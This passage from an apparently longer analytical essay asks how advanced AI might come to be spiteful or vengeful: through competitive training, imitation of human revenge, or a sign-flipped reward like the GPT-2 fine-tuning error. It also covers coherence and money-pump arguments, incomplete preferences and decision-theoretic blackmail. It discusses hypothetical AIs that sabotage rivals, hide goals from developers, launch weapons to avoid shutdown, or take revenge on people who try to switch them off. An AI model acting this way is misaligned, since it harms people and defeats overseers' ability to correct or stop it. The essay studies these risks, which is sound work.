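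They also ran simulations with populations of ten agents. In one, the agents sometimes played a game in which they harmed each other strongly, and otherwise one in which they helped each other slightly. The population became spiteful even when only a small minority of the games were harmful, and raising that share above about 10% made little further difference. When help and harm were equally strong and equally common, the population became somewhat altruistic.

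Another objection is that two spiteful agents do badly against each other. Agents that recognised their own kind could cooperate among themselves, imitate spiteful agents when they met them, and eventually displace them. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that this strategy is more complex and so takes more resources. This reply may be weaker for superintelligent AIs, which might need few resources to recognise one another.

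A reader of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* asked how spite could be intrinsic if an agent has it because it is useful. Spite helps the agent get through selection, but that is not the agent's own reason for acting spitefully. People evolved an appetite for sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but they eat cake because they like it. Similarly, an AI could come out of training wanting revenge for its own sake, even where revenge was useless. Unlike the AI that Omohundro imagined, which would have chosen its new goal knowingly, this one would never have had to think about adopting the goal.

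### When training ranks agents against each other

Spite can also benefit an agent when nobody knows about it, if training rewards agents for doing better than others. Suppose two AIs compete and developers keep the one with the higher score. The first expects to lose by 60 points to 65. Sabotage that lowered its own score by 10 points and its rival's by 20 would let it win by 50 to 45. If developers judged each AI only on its own score, the same sabotage would just leave the first AI 10 points worse off.

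The biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1970 that natural selection could favour harmful acts for a similar reason. Suppose an animal in a population of N gives up c offspring to cost another animal h offspring. The average number of offspring falls by (c + h)/N. The spiteful animal gains on the average if it loses less than this, which means that

h > (N − 1)c

For this kind of spite to be worthwhile in a population of five, the victim has to lose more than four times as much as the attacker. In a population of a million, the ratio is almost a million, so such spite should be very rare in large populations. But training that compares a few AIs at a time is like a small population, and with only two, any act that harms the rival more than the attacker is worthwhile.

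In many games used in training, a player can succeed only by harming an opponent. In chess, everything that helps one side hurts the other. A system trained on chess might still learn only to want checkmate, and have no wish to harm its opponent after the game. But Macé and colleagues argue that harming others is one goal that would fit such training well, so an AI might learn it. If teams competed for scarce resources, an AI might instead learn spite towards other teams.

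It is unclear how much of this argument applies to language models. A reader commented in 2023 that the training of these models had not so far included a phase of competition between agents. If that is right, the argument would not apply to them unless developers added such a phase.

### Learning revenge from people

An AI trained to imitate people could learn spite without gaining from it. If its training data includes people who retaliate even when doing so hurts them, an AI that wants to retaliate will predict them better than one that retaliates only for gain.

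People seem to want revenge for its own sake. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review by the psychologists Joshua Jackson, Virginia Choi and Michele Gelfand. When people choose a punishment, they pay more attention to whether it fits the offence than to whether it will deter anyone, though they often say they took revenge to prevent further harm. In economic games, they punish partners they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people also often feel less safe than others, which would be odd if they took revenge for protection.

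Macé and colleagues think that few people have a general wish to do serious harm to others, but that the wish to punish apparent wrongdoers is found everywhere. Spite towards outsiders is also more common than generalised spite, and has played a large part in wars and genocides. An AI that learned its goals by imitation would therefore be more likely to pick up vengefulness or hatred of a group than hostility to everyone. People also tend to overestimate how much another person's gain must come at their expense. An AI that copied this mistake could act spitefully in negotiations even if it had no desire to harm others.

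A spiteful AI might also have other malevolent traits. A comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites data on 1,261 people from Moshagen and colleagues (2018), in which spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and at 0.59 with both sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). If an AI learned these traits together from people, training against one might reduce the others. But the traits may occur together in people for reasons that don't apply to software. Manipulation is also weak evidence of malice in an AI, because an indifferent AI would manipulate people whenever this helped it achieve its goals.

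### Punishments that training never tests

Even training that rewards only useful punishment could produce an AI that punishes too much. One strategy in repeated games, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other player cheats once, then never cooperate again. If the threat works, nobody cheats, so the punishment never happens in training.

Suppose cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, and one AI would punish cheating for a single round while another would punish it forever. If both punishments are enough to deter cheating, both AIs earn 3 points in every round, so training on their scores would not favour the milder one. The difference would appear only when a partner cheated, which might happen by mistake after release.

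An AI may also learn a wish to punish cheats more easily than the skill of judging when punishment is worthwhile. If punishment was usually worthwhile in training, an AI with the simpler goal would do well there, and would go on punishing people in situations where it wasn't worthwhile. Macé and colleagues suggest that human vengeance might have a similar history. It could have evolved to deter attacks and then spread to cases where it deters nobody. They point out that some religions even promised sinners eternal torment, which would have been hard to predict from the usefulness of punishment alone.

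### Training against spite

Each of these causes suggests a change in training. Developers could score AIs on their own results instead of ranking them, replace some competitive games with tasks that teach the same skills, and leave out games like Chicken, which reward players who are known to dislike backing down. They could tell the people who provide examples not to retaliate pointlessly, or filter out examples in which someone does. They could also search for situations that provoke an AI into spiteful behaviour and penalise it there, which might catch punishments that never come up in ordinary training.

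Another suggestion is to reward an AI partly for benefiting others. If its score is its own points minus its rival's, that is like spite with a = 1. Adding 60% of the rival's points to the score reduces a to 0.4, and adding more than 100% means that helping the rival raises the AI's score.

Developers would have to do this without removing an AI's ability to deter others, because people may sometimes want it to punish those who cheat. A single act of punishment doesn't show whether an AI acts from spite. The evidence is stronger if the AI punishes someone when this can't affect anyone's later behaviour, or punishes them more than deterrence requires. Even then, the AI may be following a general policy of punishing, like Gauthier's retaliator, with no wish to hurt anyone.

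The effort could also backfire by making good AIs easier to exploit. In the bargaining example, an AI with a = 0.5 got 58.3 units from an opponent without spite. If it lost its spite and the opponent knew, it would get only 50. If the AI was acting for people and the opponent was not, people would lose the difference of 8.3 units.

Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because the opponent might not know how spiteful the AI was or might have settled on its demands beforehand. They also expect the changes to matter most if developers have failed to give an AI the goals they intended, in which case people may not lose anything when others exploit it. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm. The first reason also weakens the case for worrying about spite. If opponents can't see an AI's preferences, making it less spiteful doesn't make it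 easier to exploit, but spite also wouldn't have helped it in training by frightening them.

The case for acting early is that an AI will tend to protect whatever goals it ends up with. It is uncertain whether developers could influence those goals if the rest of their training had failed. If an AI's early motives become its final goals, developers would have to predict which motives their training would produce and which goals those motives would become. If early motives make no lasting difference, and the final goals depend only on the overall scoring rule and the kinds of solution that neural networks favour, a less competitive scoring rule might help. But it wouldn't help with an AI that was only pretending to have the goals its developers wanted. Macé and colleagues are not confident that developers could reduce spite in such an AI.

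### A reward with its sign reversed

A programming error could also make an AI want harm. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a small example. Researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue texts in ways that human raters liked. They scored it on predicted ratings, with a penalty for drifting too far from natural language.

An error made while reorganising the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model still wrote natural language but was trained to get the worst ratings. The researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. OpenAI suggested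 giving raters a way to stop the process, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt a production line.

GPT-2 did not want to upset anyone, and the fault was obvious as soon as someone looked. A similar error in a more capable AI might be harder to catch if the error happened after release, or if the AI understood that people would correct it and hid its goals.

The Arbital page *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which Yudkowsky last updated in 2017, discusses the worst case. If people built an AI that maximised V, a complete and correct account of human values, an AI that maximised −V would differ from it only by a sign. This second AI would seek whatever people most wanted to avoid, which could be much worse than death. Someone trying to blackmail the original AI could also use V to find the most effective threat.

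An apparent solution to the risk of reversed values is to make the AI dislike something harmless even more than torture. For example, it might consider the worst possible event to be someone writing a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. If its values were reversed, it would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of torturing people. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because the AI would see that people's only reason to write the number was that the AI minded. It could best prevent the event by leaving this dislike out of any successor it built.

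He prefers to build early AIs for limited tasks, without a full account of human values. Suppose an AI scores a flourishing world at 100, an empty one at 0 and a world of torture at −1,000. If the signs are reversed, torture becomes the outcome it ranks highest. If its designers had instead scored an empty world and everything worse at 0, the reversed AI would have no reason to prefer torture to an empty world. Readers objected that an AI designed this way would have no preference between extinction and something worse. They also objected that it may be hard to teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they hate, because valuing something usually means preferring it to something else.

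### How common spiteful goals might be

Spite would be rare if an AI's goals were like a random draw from all possible goals, since most possible goals don't refer to other agents' preferences. Yudkowsky argues that most simple utility functions would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that killed people, and that far fewer would lead to outcomes worse than death. This supports the view that indifference is the main danger.

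Training doesn't draw goals at random, though. An AI that learns from human writing has to predict what people want and how they behave when someone has wronged them, so it already has most of what a spiteful goal would need. Once it can represent someone's preferences, a goal of frustrating them takes hardly any more information to specify than a goal of satisfying them. The same argument makes kindness more likely too, and developers train their systems to help people far more than to hurt them. But an AI can understand revenge without wanting it, and experiments on present AI systems are better evidence about which motives they acquire.

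How much spite matters also depends on the AI's power. Between equals, a little spite changes almost nothing. At a = 0.02, the smallest share an agent accepts in the bargaining example rises only from 25 units to 26. But a superintelligence might be able to ruin people's lives while giving up very little itself. If the AI lost 1 unit by doing so and people lost 100, it would choose to harm them at any a above 0.01, which fits Christiano's point about very weak preferences.

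An AI that learned from people could have some kindness and some spite. If it gave people's gains a weight of 0.05 out of kindness and −0.02 out of spite, the total would be 0.03, so it would be kind overall and would spare them. But vengefulness might not affect the total until someone wronged the AI, so an AI that was kind to people in general might still want to hurt the ones who tried to switch it off.

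## The view that a superintelligence need not be a utility maximiser

An AI's kindness and spite can be added into one total only if it weighs everything it cares about on a single scale. People often have no such scale. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and a slightly higher salary for either might not settle it. If a superintelligence were like that, no utility function would describe its choices, and a table of expected utilities might wrongly predict when it would launch missiles or take revenge.

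The main reason to expect a superintelligence to rank outcomes on a single scale is the coherence argument. On this argument, an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can make choices that together guarantee a loss, and a very capable agent would avoid such losses.

### The argument from sure losses

Omohundro made this argument about AI in 2007 and 2008. He wrote that a system can represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities", which make it lose resources without benefit. For example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time taking taxis in a circle between the three cities.

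Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) applies the idea to a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, but refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives with less money. If he avoids such choices, his spending will roughly fit some fixed price per life, even if he would be horrified to name one. The same argument gives a cruel AI a reason to be consistently cruel.

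Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argues that a powerful AI could still look consistent to people, because they wouldn't be clever enough to spot its remaining mistakes.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit a utility function. Their theorem concerns lotteries, in the sense of sets of probabilities over outcomes, and uses four conditions, or axioms:

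- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% brings the same result either way. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
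- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if they satisfy all four.

An AI's utilities can be derived from its preferences between gambles. Suppose its best outcome is running for the long term, with a utility of 1, and its worst is destruction, with a utility of 0. If it finds permanent confinement to one data centre exactly as good as a 30% chance of running for the long term and a 70% chance of destruction, confinement has a utility of 0.3. Completeness and continuity ensure that there is a gamble exactly as good as confinement. Independence lets us replace confinement with that gamble inside any larger gamble. An even chance of confinement or running for the long term therefore has a utility of 0.5 × 0.3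 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, the same as a 65% chance of running for the long term and a 35% chance of destruction.

The theorem is not about losing money, so using it to make predictions about AI requires a separate argument that breaking each axiom leaves an agent worse off.

### Money pumps

The usual way to show this is with a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that it is irrational to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

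*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with a job offer in 1955. Contract A is for a full professorship at $5,000, B is for an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is for an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer A to B and B to C, because one step up in rank means more to you than $500, but you prefer C to A, because two steps mean less to you than $1,000. You start with A and pay the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. You now have the contract you started with and are $60 poorer.

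If you had seen the whole series coming, you would have stopped at C, because taking B would lead back to A, which you like less than C. But the dean can still get you to pay by changing the order of his offers. He first offers you A for $20. If you refuse, he offers you B for nothing, and if you refuse that, he gives you a free choice between A and C.

| Stage | What you choose between | What you choose |
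|---|---|---|
| Last | A or C, both free | C |
| Middle | B, or going on and ending up with C | B |
| First | A for $20, or going on and ending up with B | A for $20 |

This time, foresight doesn't prevent the loss. If you reason backwards from the last stage, you pay $20 at the start for a contract you could have had free by refusing twice.

Violating independence can also leave an agent worse off. Yudkowsky adapts a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice halves both chances in the first, so independence requires preferring the same prize both times.

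Suppose a coin toss will determine whether you get anything, and a switch controls what you get if you win. The switch starts at the certain $1 million. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move it to the $5 million gamble. If you win the toss, you pay another penny to move it back. You would have had the same prize and saved a penny or two if you had never touched the switch.

You take this loss only if you change your mind after the toss. If you had stuck to your first choice as a policy, as Gauthier thought a rational agent should stick to a threat, you would have paid one penny and kept the gamble you wanted.

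Yudkowsky believes the real argument for the general case is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald. He doesn't claim that examples like these are a proof.

### An agent that can't rank everything

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley reviews the theorems that writers on AI had cited and concludes that none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid needless losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and a similar one by Leonard Savage, start from axioms about preferences and don't mention losses. Other results show that an agent can lose money for certain if its probabilities are inconsistent, but they don't restrict its preferences. Wald's theorem does show that some agents could do better in some circumstances without doing worse in any, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply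 to agents with incomplete preferences.

Completeness requires more than that an agent choose something when it has to. It rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that a small improvement to one option may not resolve. For example, you might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still be unable to if you were offered an extra dollar with the egg. Completeness does allow exact indifference, as between two pots containing $10 each, where an extra dollar in either pot would decide the matter.

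A gap can allow a money pump. Suppose an AI prefers 100 chips to 99, but has a gap between either number of chips and an archive of weather records. If it has 100 chips and someone offers it the archive for them, it may accept because it has no preference. If they then offer it 99 chips for the archive, it may accept again, and it will have lost a chip for nothing. An AI that was exactly indifferent between 100 chips and the archive would have refused the 99.

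But the AI could also have refused either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an AI that has given up 100 chips for the archive won't then trade the archive for 99 chips. Refusing that trade is consistent with its preferences because it doesn't prefer the 99 chips to the archive.

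The AI can follow the policy without ever acting against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. It would not give up 100 chips if everything it could get later were worse than 100 chips, so at least one later option, say the archive, is not worse. Any option the AI prefers to the archive is also not worse than 100 chips, because otherwise transitivity would make the archive worse too. The AI can therefore take whichever option it likes best under the policy.

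Gustafsson also describes a money pump that seems to force the agent to pay. It assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. If so, having turned down 100 chips earlier can't make it irrational to accept 99 now, so the AI has to guard against that loss in advance, and someone can charge it for doing so. Thornley replies that, whether or not this principle is true of rationality, an AI might remember what it had turned down and act accordingly. He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

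If Thornley is right, an agent could avoid self-defeating trades without maximising anything, but that wouldn't make it safe. Suppose an AI has a preferential gap between leaving people in peace and winning a war for control of their cities, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A policy of avoiding self-defeating trades wouldn't stop it from starting the war, and starting the war wouldn't be a mistake by its own standards. Its preferences also wouldn't allow anyone to predict which option it would choose.

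A gap in the right place in an AI's preferences might help, however. Thornley has proposed training AIs to have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown. In the launch example, the AI that expected people to switch it off within the hour launched because it preferred a 2.5% chance of running for the long term to a 1% chance. If it had no preference between stopping now and running for longer, it would lose this reason to launch. It would still need a further rule against launching, since the gap alone wouldn't make it prefer shutdown.

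### Whether the gaps would close

Some of Thornley's readers thought he had refuted a claim that few people made. One pointed out that an extremely powerful AI could satisfy every axiom except in some trivial situation that never arose. It would technically have no utility function, but this would hardly change anyone's predictions. Another found completeness a reasonable assumption and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, economically useful system that lacked it. Thornley claimed only that no theorem shows that an agent that isn't a utility maximiser will be open to a sure loss in at least one situation.

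His policy may also make an agent more like a maximiser over time. Once the AI has swapped 100 chips for the archive, it treats the archive as better than 99 chips, even though it had no such preference before. After many choices, it may behave as if it had picked one of several utility functions at random and stuck to it. Two copies of the same AI could then treat people very differently because of arbitrary early choices.

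John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that agents with gaps in their preferences would have a reason to close them. They picture such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, like two people who share a pizza and disagree about the toppings.

| Topping | Utility for David | Utility for John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
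| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they can only get from mushroom to pepperoni by swapping to anchovy first, John will veto the swap to anchovy, and David will veto the swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that over 100 evenings David and John get 20 offers to swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy and 80 offers to swap an anchovy pizza for pepperoni. With the vetoes, David gets 260 units in total and John gets 120. If both gave up their vetoes, they would have 20 anchovy pizzas and 80 pepperoni, and David would get only 220.

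They can solve this by drawing lots beforehand. John gives up his veto, and David has a 25% chance of giving up his. On average they still have 80 anchovy pizzas, but the other 20 are now pepperoni instead of mushroom. David expects 280 units and John 140, so both gain. After the draw, the committee can rank all the pairs of toppings it couldn't rank before, or at least more of them. Wentworth and Lorell expect agents to keep making such bargains with themselves until a single utility function describes what they do.

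This could matter a great deal if one part of an AI cared about people and could veto any plan that hurt them. That part might agree to give up its veto in some cases in return for better treatment of people in others, and the AI would then harm some people it would previously have spared.

Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive and not fully rigorous. In it, the committee plans ahead when it signs the contract but not when it trades. That would be strange for a single mind, though less so if a designer or a training process set the mind's preferences. The members must also agree about how likely each offer is. If David expected far more chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni than John did, there might be no odds that both would accept.

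Vetoing every trade that isn't a clear improvement is also a poor way to handle gaps. Suppose the AI can swap 100 chips for the archive and then the archive for 101 chips. Under the veto rule, it refuses the first trade and never gets the extra chip, whereas Thornley's policy allows it to accept both. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives theorems supporting the general claim that agents with gaps need not choose strategies strictly worse than others available to them.

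So greater intelligence might not fill the gaps by itself, since an intelligent agent could plan around them. Developers might fill them anyway, for example by rewarding an AI for giving a definite answer to every comparison.

### A pull towards goals

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that calling an AI a utility maximiser reveals little, because some utility function fits any behaviour, even a creature's twitching. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives an example that looks like a money pump. An agent swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case each trade got it what it wanted.

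Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that whether an agent is consistent depends on what it actually wants, not only on whether an observer can invent goals that fit its behaviour. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

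Similarly, an AI might sell its user a series of gym memberships because it weighed money against fitness differently each time. If the AI wanted the user to have both money and a good membership, it and the people who built it would have a reason to change how it chose, even though someone could describe its behaviour as a taste for that exact series of sales. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it's Tuesday. You and the AI together could have done better, so you have a reason to correct it.

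Grace concludes that there is a pull towards consistency, and probably towards behaviour that looks goal-directed, but she doesn't know how strong it is. People still choose inconsistently between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Shah responded that the claim she was answering was not the one he had meant.

This pull should make self-defeating acts less common, because it leads the AI to resolve the conflicts that cause them. Its effect on cruelty depends on how the AI resolves them. An AI that sometimes wanted revenge and sometimes wanted to get on with its work might decide that revenge was a waste of time, or that it had been too lenient.

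### The costs of being consistent

The philosopher Adam Bales thinks the coherence argument fails for a more practical reason. Making an AI immune to money pumps takes effort, and he suspects that complete immunity would not be worth it. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that the money pump for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. But he argues that even a sound money pump matters only if someone is likely to use it.

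To use a money pump on an AI, someone would have to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and own the things it wanted to trade for. They would usually have easier methods, such as lying, trading on better information, or threatening invasion, all of which work even on agents with perfectly consistent preferences. Teaching an AI about the stock market might save it more money than making it obey the axioms.

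Successful organisations often tolerate some inconsistency. Bales describes a company board that decides by majority vote among three plans, X, Y and Z.

| Board member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | X | Y | Z |
| Bob | Y | Z | X |
| Carol | Z | X | Y |

Alice, Bob and Carol make up a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Carol prefer X to Y, Alice and Bob prefer Y to Z, and Bob and Carol prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore circular, even though no member's are. Many companies keep majority voting despite operating in highly competitive markets, presumably because nobody exploits this circularity to take their money, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

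More intelligent agents might even find the axioms harder to satisfy, because a mind that notices more differences between situations has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do.

An AI with circular preferences may also not want to build a consistent successor. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. Suppose the successor prefers A to C instead. It might then spend resources on getting A when it could have had C, the outcome its maker prefers.

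Another reason a superintelligence might not be a utility maximiser is that exact answers can take a lot of computation. An AI could reduce the computation by dividing the world into fewer, broader possibilities, but it would then miss details that matter. It might do better to be consistent only in common situations, or in those where others were likely to exploit inconsistency.

Bales therefore expects the pressure to avoid exploitation to bring AIs closer to maximising utility, but doesn't say how close. This pressure would be weak in a nuclear crisis, which is rare and isn't a trade that a rival could repeat for profit. An AI that bargained faultlessly over chips and electricity every day might still act inconsistently in a nuclear crisis.

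He suggests that finding out which goals AIs are likely to develop may be more useful than settling whether they satisfy every axiom. Several kinds of agent that people might build would violate some of the axioms.

### Fixed prohibitions

An AI with an absolute prohibition, like those Barrington suggested, violates the continuity axiom. If it prefers 101 chips to 100, and 100 chips to causing a nuclear war, it will refuse any gamble that offers one more chip but carries even a tiny chance of causing a war.

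Continuity is the axiom with the weakest money-pump argument. Bales explains that someone can get an agent whose prohibition violates continuity to pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 0.1% risk, or a risk as small as they like. The agent may be overpaying, but it gets a lower risk in return, so it does not suffer a sure loss. A capable AI would not need to give up its prohibition to avoid this kind of exploitation.

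A prohibition on launching nuclear weapons would make several of the acts discussed so far much less likely. The AI would not launch to escape shutdown or because it liked the odds of a gamble, and a spiteful AI would have to find other ways to hurt people. An AI with this prohibition also couldn't credibly threaten a launch, so it would have no reason to join a race to commit to one. If its rivals knew about the prohibition, they could attack without fearing nuclear retaliation. The AI might then lose its future, but this wouldn't be self-defeating, since it would prefer that loss to breaking its rule.

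The effect of a rule against missile launches depends on its wording. An AI whose overriding goal is to minimise launches by anyone might launch one missile to stop a rival from launching ten. A ban on its own launches would prevent this, but might leave it free to build a successor without the ban.

Barrington's proposal to round very small risks down to zero creates another weakness. Suppose an AI ignores any risk of causing a war below 0.1%. If it takes 1,000 separate actions that each carry a risk of 0.09%, it has about a 59% chance of causing at least one war. It could avoid this by considering the combined risk of the whole series, but it would then have to decide which actions belonged to the same series. If it included everything it would ever do, it might hardly be able to act at all.

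### Goals that vary with context

An AI could also want different things in different circumstances. Its utility function would then be u(o, c) rather than u(o), where c is its present context, such as what it has just read or who is talking to it. Alex Turner's shard theory describes minds roughly this way, as collections of motives that particular situations bring out.

Training may not give an AI a single stable goal. Suppose developers train two AIs to go from A to D by way of B and C. One wants to reach D from the start and plans the route. The other wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They behave identically in training, so they get the same score. If they end up at an unfamiliar point E, the first will look for a way to D, but the second may want something that nobody foresaw.

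One argument for expecting such AIs is that far more functions have the form u(o, c) than u(o). This proves little by itself, because training doesn't pick functions at random. Training on long, varied tasks could also favour a planner, which may succeed where a system with only local wants would fail. The "hot mess" hypothesis, that AIs become less consistent as they grow more intelligent, suggests the opposite.

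An AI whose goals changed over time would be less likely to succeed at long schemes. If a takeover needed 24 months of work and the AI had a 10% chance each month of permanently losing interest, it would finish about 8% of the time.

An irreversible act is different, because the AI has to want it only once. If there is a 1% chance each month that circumstances will make it want a war, there is about a 70% chance that this will happen at least once in ten years. The AI might want peace again a day later, after the war has destroyed its power supply. It would then have defeated the goals it has almost all the time, though not the ones it had when it started the war. Contextual goals therefore make this kind of self-destruction more likely, along with revenge in the situations that provoke it.

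The AI might foresee this. While it wanted peace, it would have a reason to lock away the launch codes or change itself so that it would never want a war, just as a maximiser has a reason to protect its goals. But it would have an equal reason to make its desire for revenge permanent while that desire was active. Which goal lasted could depend on which one was active when the AI first became able to rewrite itself.

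### Humanlike motives

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that present models are psychologically more complex than the usual argument for power-seeking assumes. He thinks that argument assumes an AI will pursue a single narrow goal and care only about results. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives and characters, or "personas", while learning to predict huge amounts of human writing, and later training mostly selects among these instead of creating a new goal. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so that the model doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone.

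If this view is right, the argument that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power is weaker. A person with several ordinary motives usually stops gathering money or influence at some point, even though more would be useful. An AI with a similar mix of motives might do the same.

Amodei thinks such an AI could still be dangerous, even if it didn't want power. He suggests that it might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and decide to exterminate people because of how they treat animals. It might come to believe it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else. It could also develop a personality that people would call paranoid, violent or unstable.

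Some of these cases fit the utility-maximiser model. An AI that mistakes the world for a game is wrong about the facts, and one that exterminates people for the sake of animals may be following its values consistently. An unstable AI fits the model less well. People sometimes ruin themselves out of anger, pride or despair, and regret it if they survive. An AI that had taken on such a character might launch missiles even though it knew this would destroy what it cared about most.

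Humanlike motives therefore make cruelty and self-defeating acts more likely than they would be in an indifferent maximiser, but they also make compassion more likely. Developers may also find it easier to encourage one familiar character than to write down a complete set of goals. However, Amodei's evidence comes from current models, and further training on long tasks with measurable results might make a character with many motives more like a maximiser.

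The number of copies matters too. If an AI company ran a million copies of a kind and stable AI, and events pushed one in 100,000 of them into a vengeful character, ten copies would want revenge. The damage they could do would depend on what they had access to and whether the other copies tried to stop them.

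## Whether more capable agents would stop making threats and carrying them out

An AI might carry out a failed threat in anger and regret it, or do so calmly as a matter of policy. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to avoid making threats and carrying them out. He thinks they would refuse to give in to threats, everyone would know it, and so nobody would gain by threatening them. His critics answer that intelligence may help the threatener as much as the target.

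The formula for expected utility uses the probability of each outcome given an act. Decision theories disagree about how to work out that probability when someone else has predicted the act.

### One blackmail case under two decision theories

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, describes a case in which Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over a secret. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too and both of them suffer. Suppose Donald would lose 10 units by paying and 100 if his secret came out. Stormy guesses correctly 95% of the time whether he would pay, and she blackmails him only if she expects him to pay.

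Causal decision theory is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Once the demand has arrived, Donald can't undo it. He loses 10 if he pays and 100 if he refuses, so he pays. Stormy makes the demand because she can foresee that he will pay.

Under logical decision theory, Donald instead chooses as if his choice also determined what Stormy predicts. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out the best-known version, and compares an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they will give the same answer to the same sum. Donald's decision and Stormy's guess are linked in this way, so he should choose the policy that would serve him best given that she will probably guess it.

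| Donald's policy | Chance that Stormy blackmails him | Cost if she does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 95% | 10 | 9.5 |
| Refuse | 5% | 100 | 5 |

A logical decision theorist therefore refuses, even when Stormy has guessed wrong and already made the demand. His choice depends on how well she predicts him. If she were right only 90% of the time, he would lose 10 on average by refusing and 9 by paying, so he would pay.

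Threateners can use the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as an advantage of their theory that agents who follow it don't need to bind themselves in advance, because they can act on the best disposition. In the earlier example of a threat with a 95% chance of success, the policy of threatening was worth 4.5 units. To carry out the threat after a refusal, an AI that followed causal decision theory would need to have started a program it couldn't stop, while one that followed logical decision theory might launch without such a program. Changing an AI's decision theory could therefore make its threats more credible, and would reduce the number of threats only if targets changed too.

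### The Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Yudkowsky adds a third option, Nuke, and both players lose 100 if either chooses it. The other payoffs here are the usual ones, with player A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects | B nukes |
|---|---|---|---|
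| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |
| **A nukes** | −100, −100 | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

*Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* presents an earlier version, crediting the example to Yudkowsky. In it, a baron can predict how a countess will respond to any tactic he adopts. If he has no nuclear weapons, his best tactic is to copy her move, so she cooperates and each gets 3. If he has them, he does better by threatening to nuke them both unless she cooperates, while defecting himself. She still cooperates, so he gets 5 and she gets nothing.

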